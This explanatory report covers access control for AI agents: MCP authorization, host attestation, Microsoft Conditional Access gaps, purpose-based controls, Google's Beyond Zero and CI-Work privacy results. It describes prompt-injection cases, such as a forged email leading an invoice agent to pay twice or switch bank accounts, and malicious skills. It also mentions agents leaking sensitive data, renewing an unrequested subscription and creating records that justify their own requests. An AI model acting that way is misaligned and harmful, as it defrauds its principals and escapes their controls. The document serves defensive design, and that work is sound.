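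Like Tallam's formula, this one cannot stop a forged email from persuading the agent to misuse a permitted operation, for example by paying invoice 4471 twice. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one record of who delegated authority to whom and another of where the information behind an action came from. The intersection uses only the delegation record.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

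The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to call tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. A tool's provider runs an MCP server, and the agent's harness contains an MCP client that connects to it.

*Authorization* (2026) sets out the Model Context Protocol's current access rules, part of the version released on 28 July 2026. The rules are optional and apply only to connections over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A tool that runs as a local program and communicates through standard input and output gets its credentials from its environment instead.

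Over HTTP, an MCP server rejects a request that has no token and can reply with the permission it requires, such as "files:read". The client finds the authorization server, the user approves the access in a browser, and the client receives a token for that MCP server. The MCP server must check that the token was issued for it and must not accept or pass on any other token. This limits the confused-deputy problem. For example, the operator of a calendar tool cannot use the token it receives to open the user's files elsewhere.

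The protocol also has a procedure for asking for more. Suppose an agent with "files:read" tries to save a file. The server refuses and replies that the operation needs "files:write", and the client should then request both:

{files:read} ∪ {files:write} = {files:read, files:write}

The symbol ∪ means the union, which contains everything in either set. Keeping the old permissions saves the user from approving them again, but the token can gain permissions with every new operation. Under least privilege, it would cover only the current task. Silverlock's solution lets the client request more permissions only within the task's ceiling. Without such a ceiling, the limit depends on the authorization server's policy and on whether the user reads the approval screen.

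Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical MCP deployment involves more than two parties. The July release tightened the rules about which of them a client may trust. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client must now compare the authorization server's identity, when the server supplies it, with the one it expected, and must keep credentials from different authorization servers separate. The release favours a new way of identifying client software, which uses the address of a web page describing the client as its identifier. That page identifies the software but does not show which copy is running or what task it has.

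Scopes such as "files:write" are also coarse. The core rules do not define limits on a tool's arguments, so the harness or the tool server has to enforce them. The core specification uses bearer tokens, so an attacker who steals one can use it until it expires. Optional extensions can add to the core rules. MLOps Community's *MCP 2026–07–28* reports that an extension for centrally managed company access became stable in mid-2026.

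### Internet standards for agent identity

The main IETF document on the subject began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a proposal by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026). A working group on workload identity, meaning the identity of running software, has since adopted it and replaced it with its own draft. The July text of the IETF proposal describes how to apply existing standards, including OAuth, to agents and tries to identify what is missing, but it does not define a new protocol.

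Some of the pieces it builds on are unfinished. IETF minutes from July 2026 show the same group still working on a standard credential for running software and on a token that lets the software prove it holds a key. The group hoped to finish the credential before its next meeting.

Two other drafts, both individual proposals rather than agreed standards, address gaps in token exchange. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the "act" claim can hold a chain of actors but that there are no common rules for preserving or checking the chain over several exchanges. They propose six ways to do so, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether anyone can verify it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to describe delegated actors in different kinds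 of token or to record each actor's type.

Silverlock also discusses AAuth, a protocol that would identify each running instance of an agent and optionally attach a "mission" to its access. AAuth comes closer to identifying the task, but it is also a draft.

### One agent for people with different permissions

All these designs assume the agent acts for one person or service at a time. The "sub" claim identifies a single subject, and the "act" claim records a chain of actors, not a group of people with equal standing. Many companies would like an agent that serves a whole team in a shared channel. Silverlock calls this the multiplayer access control problem and is "not comfortable saying" that anyone can build a complete solution today.

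In Silverlock's example, Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, and Bob then asks a question about it. If the answer draws on Alice's source, Bob learns something the company meant to keep from him. Stored answers can leak information in the same way if the agent produces an answer with Alice's permissions and later reuses it for Bob.

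The intersection formula has no obvious value for *P* here. Using everything that either person may see would leak the revenue data. One safe choice is to use only what both may see:

*P* = *P*(Alice) ∩ *P*(Bob)

This gets worse as the group grows. Suppose each of ten people can read 80 per cent of the company's documents, and each person's access is independent of the others'. The share that all ten can read is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Colleagues' permissions usually overlap more than that, but one new member with little access could still make the agent much less useful to everyone.

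Another safe choice is to run a separate task for each person, with its own context and stored answers. Alice and Bob then each get the full benefit of their own access, but they lose the shared context that made a team agent attractive. The agent may repeat work for each person, and it cannot use what it learned for Alice when it answers Bob in the same conversation.

Giving the model everything instead, and trusting it to decide what to tell each person, looks risky on the available evidence. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, a 2026 study by Yang, Zhu and colleagues, treated the problem as making decisions for several principals at once. As Silverlock summarises it, the agents were inconsistent about whose wishes came first when users had conflicting goals, violated privacy more often as conversations went on, and had trouble coordinating the users. Silverlock also cites CI-Work,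 a test of agents in simulated office tasks, which found privacy violations at rates between 15.8 and 50.9 per cent. Simulations cannot establish how often real companies would suffer leaks, but these rates are far too high to rely on a model's discretion alone.

A more ambitious approach would label every document, tool result and stored answer, recording whose authority was used to obtain it. Software outside the model would compare the labels with the permissions of whoever is asking, first when data enters the context and again before the agent sends an answer. Silverlock suggests this approach but identifies no widely deployed system that implements it end to end. The labels are hard to preserve inside the model, which can blend several documents into one sentence. A cautious system would have to assume that an answer draws on everything in the context, so a single revenue table that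 Alice opened early in a conversation could prevent the agent from answering any of Bob's later questions.

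## Using the condition of the host in the decision

The rule for paying invoice 4471 requires the agent to run on a company server with current security patches. This is a condition on host posture, the security state of the machine or runtime the agent runs on. Posture matters because the harness holds the agent's private key and checks its tool calls against the task grant. An intruder who controls the server could change a payment after that check or use the key to sign other requests.

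### What a posture report contains

| Signal | What it guards against | Limit when the host runs an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patch level | Attacks through known flaws | A check of the operating system may miss an outdated harness |
| Disk encryption | Someone reading data from a stolen disk | It gives little protection while the machine is running |
| Endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity | Known malware and suspicious behaviour | A manipulated agent may use only ordinary, permitted tools |
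| Isolation | One program reaching another's files or memory | It does not restrict the tools that the harness offers on purpose |
| Verified software image | Someone altering the approved software | It does not cover the emails and web pages the agent reads later |

The policy should check the harness's patch level separately from the operating system's. A laptop with a fully patched operating system can still have an old copy of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on users' own machines. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) count more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, five of them critical.

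On company laptops, management software usually collects these facts and sends them to a central service. Microsoft Intune, for example, checks whether each device meets the company's minimum configuration requirements. Facts that arrive with the request are weaker evidence. Entra Diff's *Conditional Access*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a warning that device platform information is unverified and that senders can modify it.

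A report also goes out of date. Intune's inventory of installed applications is off by default, and once an administrator turns it on, active devices report several times a day, according to KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents*. The decision may then last as long as the token it produced. Microsoft applies its access policies when it issues or refreshes a token, although some services can also react to certain events in near real time. Without such a reaction, the longest time an unhealthy machine can keep its access is roughly:

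longest delay = time between reports + processing time + token lifetime

If reports arrive every six hours, processing takes ten minutes and a token lasts one hour, the delay could reach seven hours and ten minutes. Reporting every five minutes and shortening the token's life to ten minutes would cut the maximum delay to 25 minutes.

### One attestation exchange

Management software runs on the machine it is checking, so an intruder with full control of that machine may be able to send false reports. Remote attestation relies less on that software. A protected chip signs a record of the machine's state, and a separate service assesses the record. In the IETF's Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) architecture, published in 2023, the machine being checked is called the attester, the service that assesses its evidence is the verifier, and the party that uses the result is the relying party.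 For the invoice agent, these could be the server, a company attestation service and the decision point.

Suppose the server has a Trusted Platform Module, a common type of security chip. The exchange could go as follows:

1. As the server starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The chip folds each fingerprint *m*ᵢ into a register: *r*ᵢ = hash(*r*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *m*ᵢ), where ‖ means joining two values together. Software that starts later cannot remove an earlier entry.
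2. At 09:13 the verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The chip signs the register's value and the nonce with a key that never leaves the chip. The server returns this evidence with a log of the individual fingerprints.
4. The verifier checks the signature, using a certificate in which the chip's manufacturer vouches for the chip. It also checks the nonce, recalculates the register from the log and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.
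5. The verifier signs a result. It might state that the server started from the approved image with isolation switched on, and that the result is valid for five minutes.
6. The decision point checks the verifier's signature and applies its own policy to the result.

Steps 4 and 6 are separate judgements. A verifier may accept a server that is missing a week's patches, and the decision point may still refuse to let that server make payments.

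The RATS architecture describes two ways to deliver the verdict. In the passport model, the server obtains the verdict and shows it to each service it uses. In the background-check model, the service receives the evidence and sends it to the verifier. A passport saves work when the agent makes many requests, but the service may rely on an older verdict. A company could accept a passport for reading invoices and require a background check for each payment.

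The nonce proves that the chip signed the evidence after 09:13, but the measurements may date from a start-up three weeks earlier. An intruder who exploits a flaw in approved software while it is running leaves those measurements unchanged. Linux can also measure programs as they start, which provides more recent measurements, but this still may not detect an attack that runs entirely inside the memory of an approved program.

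A compromised server could also pass the nonce to a healthy one and return the healthy server's evidence as its own. The company can prevent this by making the evidence cover the public key that the harness's token is bound to, provided the private key cannot leave the attested machine.

### From a healthy machine to a named workload

Attestation can show that a server is in good condition, but several programs may be running on it. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for giving running software an identity. Each identity is a name made up of an organisation's domain and a path, such as finance/invoice-agent. SPIRE, a widely used implementation, checks the machine first and then the program.

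A small SPIRE program on the server proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on. In a cloud, the proof may be a document signed by the cloud provider. The harness then requests an identity from the local SPIRE program without supplying a password. The local program identifies the requesting process through the operating system and looks up facts about it, such as its user account, container image or program file hash. If those facts match an entry that an administrator has registered, the harness receives a certificate, valid for an hour by default, with the name finance/invoice-agent.

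The registered entry needs to be narrow. If it checks only the user account, a command that the model runs under the same account can obtain the same certificate. An administrator can prevent this by running the model's commands in a separate account or container and adding the hash of the harness to the entry.

A SPIFFE name also does not include a patch level. The cloud provider's document identifies the virtual machine but does not show that its software is up to date. A company that wants the name to imply good posture has to require a recent attestation result before issuing the certificate. Alternatively, it can send the result to the decision point as a separate attribute, which is more useful when posture changes before the certificate expires.

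### What Microsoft's access rules check for agents

An employee who fails a device check can install an update and try again, but an agent working in the background has no user present to do this and may not have a device at all. Microsoft notes that agents usually do not supply the signals it relies on for people, such as a second sign-in factor, the state of a managed device or a location.

Microsoft's Conditional Access policy engine decides whether to issue a token. In the week of 1 June, Microsoft (2026) introduced device compliance checks for agents that have their own user accounts and work on Cloud PCs, which are Windows computers hosted by Microsoft. This made part of its May 2026 guidance out of date. *Design Conditional Access Posture for Agents* had listed agent risk as the only condition available for agents and blocking as the only control, and had ruled out device checks because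 agents have no interactive sessions.

The check available now depends on how the agent obtains access:

| Access method | Whose policy applies | Host check |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a signed-in user | The user's | The user's policy can require a compliant device |
| With the agent's own identity | The agent identity's | None |
| Through the agent's own user account | That account's | A compliant device or network, if the agent runs on a suitable machine |

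The May description still fits the middle row. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* offers agent risk as the only condition and blocking as the only control, and the policies in a Microsoft guide from November 2026 still only block. The risk level comes mainly from behaviour, such as a spike in sign-ins or attempts to reach unfamiliar resources. An unpatched server may show none of these signs until someone exploits it.

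The new device check cannot cover agents that run directly in Microsoft's cloud, because they have no device to check. A rule requiring a compliant device would block them permanently, so Microsoft tells administrators to limit the rule to sessions that start on an endpoint, meaning a machine such as a Cloud PC. The other agents then get no host check, and an administrator needs a separate rule for them, such as one that blocks every agent the company has not approved.

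Other gaps come from the way the engine sorts identities. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* notes that a policy for "all users" leaves out agents' user accounts, and that a policy for agent identities does not cover agents acting for a signed-in user. The engine allows an agent's token requests if no policy is in place. An agent that uses an API key, a fixed secret that a service accepts directly, bypasses Conditional Access.

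Cloud PCs for agents have one advantage over an employee's laptop because Microsoft resets them after each task, so a file that an attacker plants during one task should not survive into the next. An agent takes a machine from a shared pool for each task. The agent's identity belongs to the session, and the compliance check has to cover whichever machine that session received. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a private preview of persistent Cloud PCs for long-running work, which will need closer monitoring because Microsoft does not reset them after every task.

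### On a laptop, in the cloud or split between them

OpenAI distinguishes local, remote and hybrid harnesses, and warns that a harness does not provide isolation by itself. The location of the harness determines which host's posture the decision point should check.

If the harness runs on the clerk's laptop, the laptop's condition matters most, because it holds the agent's files and credentials and runs its commands. The model may still run on a provider's servers, and the provider then receives the prompts and tool results. Checking the laptop doesn't show how well those servers protect that data.

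The clerk and the agent also share the laptop, so a decision about the device affects both. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) describes a preview feature that marks a device as noncompliant if it has an unwanted agent application. Conditional Access can then block the device from company resources, even while the agent is inactive. The employee can remove the application, ask for a new check and regain access. However, the feature cannot check for editor extensions, standalone program files or packages from npm, a popular source of JavaScript software. Many programming agents come in these forms, so the check may lock out an employee with a desktop chatbot but miss a developer's command-line agent.

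Restricting only the agent would be less disruptive than restricting the employee too. Microsoft (2026) announced controls in November for restricting a risky agent while the employee keeps access. These controls require the system to distinguish the agent from the employee, which is impossible if the agent signs in with the employee's password.

When a harness runs in a cloud container, the decision point needs facts about both the container and the machine underneath. A container packages a program with the files it needs but usually shares the machine's operating system kernel, so a verified container image on an unpatched machine is still exposed. The condition of the clerk's laptop matters when the task is requested, because an intruder there could request a fraudulent one. Once the task is running, an unpatched laptop is a poor reason to stop a healthy container, unless the company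 suspects that the original request was false.

In a hybrid, a remote harness may use a connector, a program inside the company's network that carries out actions on local systems. OpenAI points out that the company still manages its own connector when a provider's agent sends the request. If the connector reads an invoice and returns it to the harness, the connector's host handles the original file and the harness's host receives a copy. An intruder on either machine could steal it. The safe rule is to allow only what both hosts' conditions permit:

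*H* = *H*(harness) ∩ *H*(connector)

Here *H* is the set of operations that host posture allows. Averaging the posture scores of two machines would be dangerous, because a very good score for one could hide a compromise of the other. If the company cannot attest a provider's servers, it has to decide which operations to permit based on an audit or contract, and leave the rest out of *H*(harness).

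### The same task under changing conditions

For invoice 4471, the task template, the clerk, the agent service and the resource owners together allowed two operations, reading the invoice and creating a payment. Host posture adds one more set to that intersection:

effective authority = *T* ∩ *P* ∩ *S* ∩ *R* ∩ *H*

Suppose the company defines *H* as follows:

| Condition of the server | *H* | Access |
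|---|---|---|
| Approved image, isolation on, no urgent patch missing, evidence less than five minutes old | {read invoice, create payment} | Full |
| Approved image and isolation on, but an urgent patch is missing or the evidence is five to thirty minutes old | {read invoice} | Read-only |
| Wrong image, isolation off, signs of an intruder, or no evidence from the last thirty minutes | ∅, the empty set | None |

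The company has decided that a missing patch is too risky for payments but acceptable for reading an invoice. It might choose differently for medical records, since nobody can undo a disclosure. The task then runs like this:

| Time | Event | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | The server passes attestation, and the task starts with a ten-minute token | Full |
| 09:16 | The agent reads the invoice | Full |
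| 09:18 | A software supplier releases an urgent patch, which the server does not have | Read-only |
| 09:19 | The agent tries to create the payment | Read-only |
| 09:21 | Endpoint protection finds an unknown program reading the harness's memory | None |

The company's list of urgent patches changed at 09:18, but the server itself did not. Every similar server may have lost the ability to make payments at the same moment. A grace period of a few days would avoid this for ordinary patches, but it would be risky for a flaw that attackers are already using.

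The token is valid until 09:24, so the payment service will accept it at 09:19 unless it has received the new verdict. The service can query the decision point before each payment, or the decision point can send a cancellation as soon as the host's posture changes. Querying delays every payment. Cancellation is faster, but if the message is lost, the old permission stays in place, so a company may want both methods for large payments.

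If a payment was already under way at 09:18, the payment service may have completed it while the harness was still waiting for an answer. If the company then restarts the task on a patched server, the new run could pay the supplier again. The replacement task should first look up the invoice's payment status, or use the original payment reference so that the service can detect a duplicate.

After the discovery at 09:21, the company should do more than refuse the next request, because the intruder may have copied credentials. OpenAI recommends responding to a compromise by stopping the issue of new credentials, ending the affected tasks and sessions, and alerting the services the agent uses. Allowing read-only access would be a mistake, because the intruder could keep collecting data. The company cannot recover the invoice details that the agent read at 09:16.

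The right way to recover depends on what went wrong with the server. If it was missing a patch, the harness can install the patch, pass a new attestation and continue. If there was an intrusion, the agent's context may contain text that the intruder added, and even a clean server would reload it. The company should then restart the task from the original request, with new credentials.

### A healthy host with a manipulated agent

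Attestation compares software with a known good version, and most messages that enter an agent's context have no such version. A verifier could compute the fingerprint of every message, but it couldn't use the fingerprints to tell a harmless invoice from a prompt injection, because both would be new.

A server can run only genuine programs and still mix trusted and untrusted data. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw and three similar agents, including one built with security as a main goal and one that wraps an existing agent in a protected runtime. All four put trusted and untrusted data into the same model context. They also enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who compromised that code could also reach the file controls. Attestation would correctly show that a server was running the approved software, even if that software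 had this design.

OpenClaw and similar agents can install add-ons called skills, which are mostly written instructions, although some include programs. Pirch and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that documented hundreds of malicious skills. A company can include approved skill files in its verified image and refuse to load others. This would detect a replaced skill, but an approved skill can still lead to different tool calls when the context changes.

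If a forged email causes the invoice agent to pay invoice 4471 twice, the server's image, patches and isolation do not change, so the server can still pass attestation before each payment.

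## Using business purpose in the decision

A decision point that could test business purpose would refuse a second payment of invoice 4471, because the debt is already settled. Purpose is harder to test than a patch level, because a security chip can sign a measurement of software but no device can measure why someone wants to open a file. Database researchers were already working on this problem in the 1990s.

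### From signatures to purposes

*Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* (Thomas and Sandhu, 1997) starts from paper forms, where a signature permits certain actions for a limited time and the signer usually takes responsibility for them. Ordinary computer permissions aren't tied to a particular piece of work, so an employee with permission to issue refunds can issue any number of them, whether or not a customer has asked for one.

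Thomas and Sandhu therefore modelled an "authorization-step", the electronic equivalent of one signature. Any sales clerk may be allowed to sign sales orders, for example, but it is Tom who signs order 1208. The signature switches on a set of permissions. The system counts each use and switches a permission off when it reaches its limit. It can also put all the permissions on hold without cancelling the signature. This adds two parts to an ordinary permission:

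- ordinary permission = (subject, object, action)
- task-based permission = (subject, object, action, uses left, authorization-step)

For invoice 4471, the five parts would be the invoice agent, the payment service, "create payment", one use and the manager's approval. A second payment would fail because the approval would have no uses left. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) applies the same idea to AI agents. Each task maps to the tools and operations it needs, and the agent has permission to use them only while the task lasts.

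Five years after Thomas and Sandhu, IBM researchers attached purposes to the data itself. Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002), in *Hippocratic Databases*, took their inspiration from the promise of confidentiality in the doctors' oath. They proposed ten principles, including that a database should store the purposes for which it collected personal information and run only queries consistent with them. Their example is an online bookseller. Alice lets it use her data only for her purchase, while Bob also agrees to registration and book recommendations. Every query has a purpose tag, and the database checks it in three stages:

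1. Before the query runs, the database checks that the user may use that purpose and that the query reads only the fields listed for it.
2. During the query, the database hides the records of customers who have not agreed to the purpose. A query tagged "recommendations" can read Bob's book purchases but not Alice's.
3. Before returning the results, the database compares the query with the user's past queries for the same purpose.

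Mallory, a dishonest employee in customer service, tags a query "purchase" and requests credit card numbers. The database denies the query because only the charging application may read them. Mallory then requests the email addresses of all registered customers. Customer service often needs email addresses to answer questions about orders, so this query passes the first two stages. It fails the comparison with past queries because customer service normally looks up unfulfilled orders and reads fewer than 1,000 records a day.

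### The rule for matching purposes

A flat list of purposes becomes awkward when some purposes include others. In 2008, Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, arranged them in a tree. Their example looks like this:

- General purpose
  - Administration
    - Profiling
    - Analysis
  - Purchase
  - Shipping
  - Marketing
    - Direct marketing
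      - By email, which covers special offers and service updates
      - By phone
    - Third-party marketing
      - By email
      - By post

Each item of data has a set *A* of allowed purposes and a set *B* of prohibited ones. The system works out the purposes it will accept as follows:

accepted purposes = *A*↓ − *B*↕

The arrow ↓ adds everything below the chosen purposes in the tree, and ↕ adds everything below and above them. The system permits a request only if its access purpose is in the resulting set.

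Suppose a customer allows any use of an address except third-party marketing. *A*↓ is then the whole tree. *B*↕ contains third-party marketing, the two purposes below it, and the two above it, which are marketing and general purpose. A request for direct marketing by email is acceptable, but a request for "marketing" is not, because it could include third-party marketing. The employee has to state a narrower purpose.

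A company can attach these labels to a whole table, a column, a row or a single value. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes later work that enforces purposes across a whole data warehouse by automatically generating restricted views, each tied to a declared purpose.

The same rule could separate settling a debt from taking on a new commitment, a distinction the invoice agent missed when it tried to renew a subscription. However, the rule only compares labels, so the renewal would pass the comparison if the agent labeled it "settle a debt".

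### Declared, inferred and confirmed purposes

Byun and Li considered three ways to find out the purpose of a request. Users can state it, which is simple but relies entirely on their honesty. Administrators can register a purpose for each application, which works for a program with one narrow job but not for one that uses data for several purposes, as many agents do. The system can also infer the purpose from context. For example, if someone in the shipping department opens a customer's address during business hours with a particular application, the purpose is probably shipping. Byun and Li thought such inferences might be difficult to make both accurately and efficiently.

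They chose to have users state their purpose, and added a check on the user's role. In one example, only e-marketing staff responsible for service updates may state that purpose, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. This prevents a shipping clerk from claiming a marketing purpose. It would not stop Mallory, whose job in customer service is a legitimate reason to claim the purpose "purchase".

A record made by someone else can provide better evidence. For an agent, this might be a support ticket, a work assignment or an approved invoice. The three kinds of evidence fail in different ways:

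| Evidence | Example | How it can be wrong | How someone could forge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | The agent's request includes the label "settle a debt" | The agent misunderstands the task or chooses too broad a label | A planted instruction tells the agent which label to use |
| Inferred purpose | Software concludes from recent activity that the agent is paying bills | An unusual but legitimate payment looks suspicious | An attacker copies the pattern of normal payments |
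| Confirmed purpose | The payment service finds that invoice 4471 is approved and unpaid | The supplier has withdrawn the invoice, but the record is out of date | Someone submits a false invoice, or the agent approves one itself |

A confirmed purpose is only as reliable as the controls on who can change the record that confirms it. An agent that can open support tickets could create the ticket that justifies its next request. The company therefore needs to prevent an agent from creating or approving the records it relies on. The decision point also has to compare the details of the request with those in the record, because an approved invoice does not justify a payment to a different supplier or for a larger amount.

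Zhou and Zhang separate evidence that settles a detail from evidence that grants new authority. If an agent may send a report to a partner's contact, it can use a trusted directory to establish that the contact is Alice. But an instruction in a document to copy in Bob would add a recipient, which the document has no authority to do. Restricting a source to short answers does not prevent this kind of error. When a workflow checks whether a draft is approved for release, a "yes" from the wrong source could still result in confidential data being sent outside the company.

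### Google's Beyond Zero

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, May 2026) describes Google's plan for using all three kinds of evidence. The plan extends BeyondCorp from decisions about whole applications to decisions about single actions on single resources, such as whether a person or agent may read a particular document.

The decisions depend on what Valente and Zalewski call an Enterprise Security World Model. AI software builds this model from personnel records, project management systems and other company data, and keeps it up to date. It has three parts:

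| Part | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who | People and agents, with their roles, teams and seniority | The employee who controls a particular agent |
| What | The company's data and how sensitive it is | A planning document classified as highly confidential |
| How | Work assignments and normal working patterns | A task that requires data about customers A, B and C only |

Most of this work happens before anyone requests access, because running a large AI model on each request would take too long. The software reduces documents and personnel records to attributes that a decision point can look up quickly. The system also collects access logs, signals from employees' computers and records of agents' prompts, plans and tool calls.

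Beyond Zero combines fixed rules with a reasoning engine that can add further checks. The fixed rules, which Valente and Zalewski call the floor, provide a minimum level of security that administrators can verify in advance. The reasoning engine, which they call the ceiling, works at two speeds. Its fast part checks detailed attributes at the moment of access, for example to block a support worker from opening a VIP customer's account. Its slow part analyses longer stretches of activity and might detect that someone has opened 500 per cent more files than their colleagues.

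The engine can allow a request, deny it or issue a challenge. A challenge might require the user to explain the request, touch a security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval. If the risk looks serious, the system can impose a containment, which removes some or all of the user's access. Some containments end when the user passes a challenge, while others last until the security team has interviewed the user and their manager.

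In one of the paper's scenarios, an attacker buys the stolen credentials of a contract software developer and starts opening sensitive documents unrelated to the contractor's work. The access-control system then requires approval from a document's owner. In another, an administrator looks up basic information that any experienced employee would know about a system, then performs a rapid series of operations. The combination leads the access-control system to ask the user to touch a security key.

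### The SalesGenie example

The paper's main example concerns SalesGenie, an internal agent with permission to read sales reports. An employee gives it a prompt, and it tries to open a strategic planning document in Google Drive. The case proceeds as follows:

1. BeyondCorp checks the employee and the agent. Both have valid certificates and permission to read sales reports, so it allows the access.
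2. Beyond Zero looks up the employee, who works only on financial services accounts in the north-eastern United States. The employee's risk score is raised because of other recent requests with little connection to their work.
3. It looks up the document, which is classified as highly confidential because someone could use it for insider trading. Normally, only the strategy and finance teams open such data.
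4. The reasoning engine finds a rule that highly confidential data requires a valid work assignment. The employee has no matching assignment.
5. The system issues two challenges. The employee must confirm that they intended the agent to open the document, and then get approval from the team that owns it.
6. The employee fails the challenges. Meanwhile, a slower analysis of the employee's activity finds signs of an attempt to take data out of the company, and the system contains the employee's access.

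The rule in step 4 is an ordinary Boolean test:

allow without a challenge = (*r* is not highly confidential) OR (*p* has a work assignment that covers *r*)

Here *p* is the employee and *r* is the document. An attribute-based system could apply this rule without using AI at the moment of access, if somebody had already classified the document and recorded the assignment. The decision depends on a confirmed purpose, while inferred evidence mainly affects the risk score and the containment. But AI software also helps produce the records, so if it misreads a project plan, it could record an assignment that nobody approved.

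Asking the employee to confirm the request can expose a prompt injection, because the employee would not recognise the agent's action as their own. It does not protect against a dishonest employee, who would confirm the request. The owners' approval covers that case, as long as they investigate the request and do not approve it out of habit. An honest employee who joined the strategy team that morning might face both challenges if the world model had not yet recorded the move.

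Valente and Zalewski report no evaluation of Beyond Zero. They give no figures for its detection rate, mistaken challenges or delay. In *Going Beyond Zero*, Google's announcement of the project, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) write that early internal prototypes and deployments have improved detection of access abuse, but they give no figures either.

The error rate matters because Google expects the system to make thousands of decisions a second. At 1,000 a second, it would make 86.4 million a day. If it wrongly issued a challenge in one of every 100,000 decisions, employees would receive 864 unnecessary challenges a day.

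InfoQ's *Beyond Zero*, a news report on the project, quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design software company Canva. Narraway supports the project's goals but calls the paper aspirational, with some components not yet built. Other companies would also need their software suppliers to let an outside system control individual actions, which many applications do not yet support.

### Objections to deciding by inferred intent

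The records of prompts and plans that Beyond Zero collects could help it tell whether an agent is doing what its user wants. Silverlock accepts that inferred intent can contribute to a risk assessment but warns that an attacker can influence the inference with the same text that misleads the agent. Suppose a forged email says that the supplier has changed banks and the finance department has approved the new account. The agent may then produce a sensible plan to update the details and pay the invoice. A reasoning engine that reads only the plan would find a consistent explanation for the fraudulent payment.

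Some engineers quoted by InfoQ object that AI-based decisions are also hard to test. A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same facts, so an auditor can check it in advance. A language model's answer may change with the wording of a request or a new version of the model. Beyond Zero reduces this problem by turning much of the AI's output into stored attributes, which fixed rules then test. An auditor could reproduce such a decision but would still have to check whether the attributes were correct.

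Mallory's theft is the best argument for inference. The stated purpose was plausible, the role was correct and the fields were permitted, so only the unusual pattern of access revealed the theft. Fixed rules could set a daily limit on records, but someone would have to choose a sensible limit for every role and purpose. Behaviour can therefore give useful warnings even if it is too unreliable to justify new access.

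### How often models misjudge what to share

CI-Work, the office test that Silverlock cites, provides some evidence on how well models judge purpose without a fixed rule. Researchers at Microsoft and Huazhong University of Science and Technology designed it. In each case, an agent has to collect information for a work task and send it to a particular person. Some of the information is essential to the task, and some would be inappropriate to share with that recipient. For instance, a company's negotiator should not tell the other side the worst price the company would accept.

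*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses 125 scenarios, 25 written by hand and 100 produced with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They are divided equally among messages to superiors, subordinates, peers, people elsewhere in the organisation and outsiders. Each scenario contains four essential and four sensitive items, making 1,000 items in all. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simulated the email, calendar and other tools, often mixing harmless and sensitive material in one document. It also judged which items appeared in the agent's final message.

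The researchers tested nine models. A violation means that the agent disclosed at least one sensitive item in a scenario, and the results for four of the models show the range:

| Model | Scenarios with a violation | Sensitive items disclosed | Essential items included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

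DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate, but it also left out nearly half of the information the recipient needed. Across the tests, agents that included more essential items tended to disclose more sensitive ones, although the correlation was moderate (about 0.4). Agents disclosed more in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates.

These tests involved no attacker, but GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled when users listed sources for it to consult without first removing sensitive ones. In those cases, it also included less of the essential information. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason helped only slightly. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 were more useful than smaller ones but disclosed more.

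Privacy instructions in the prompt had a modest effect. A general instruction to withhold sensitive information reduced GPT-5's violation rate from 27.8 to 21.3 per cent, but also reduced the share of essential items it kept from 93.0 to 81.0 per cent. When asked to consider the sender's and recipient's roles, the model had a violation rate of 22.1 per cent and kept 84.9 per cent of the essential items.

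All nine models are older than today's best. Human reviewers agreed with the labels for essential and sensitive items in 82.5 to 95 per cent of cases, and with GPT-5.2's judgements of disclosure in 83 to 91 per cent. Fu and colleagues tested agents that were trying to complete a task, so a separate model that only checks access might do better.

The results show why a purpose check is needed both when an agent reads data and when it sends data out. An agent may have a good reason to read a meeting transcript but no reason to send all of it to a customer. Byun and Li's labels work well for a database in which each value has its own cell, but they are harder to apply to a transcript in which one sentence contains both a delivery date and a confidential price.

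### Reducing authority before judging intent

Silverlock's alternative is to set narrow limits in the task template before the agent starts, so that fewer decisions depend on the agent's intent. A company needs a template for each kind of task but not for each run.

With this approach, a SalesGenie task for summarising sales reports would have access only to those reports. The system would refuse the request for the planning document without calculating a risk score or asking the employee to confirm. An employee who needed the document would have to start another task with broader authority. This is inconvenient if people often discover what they need halfway through their work, and a company might respond by writing templates that grant too much access.

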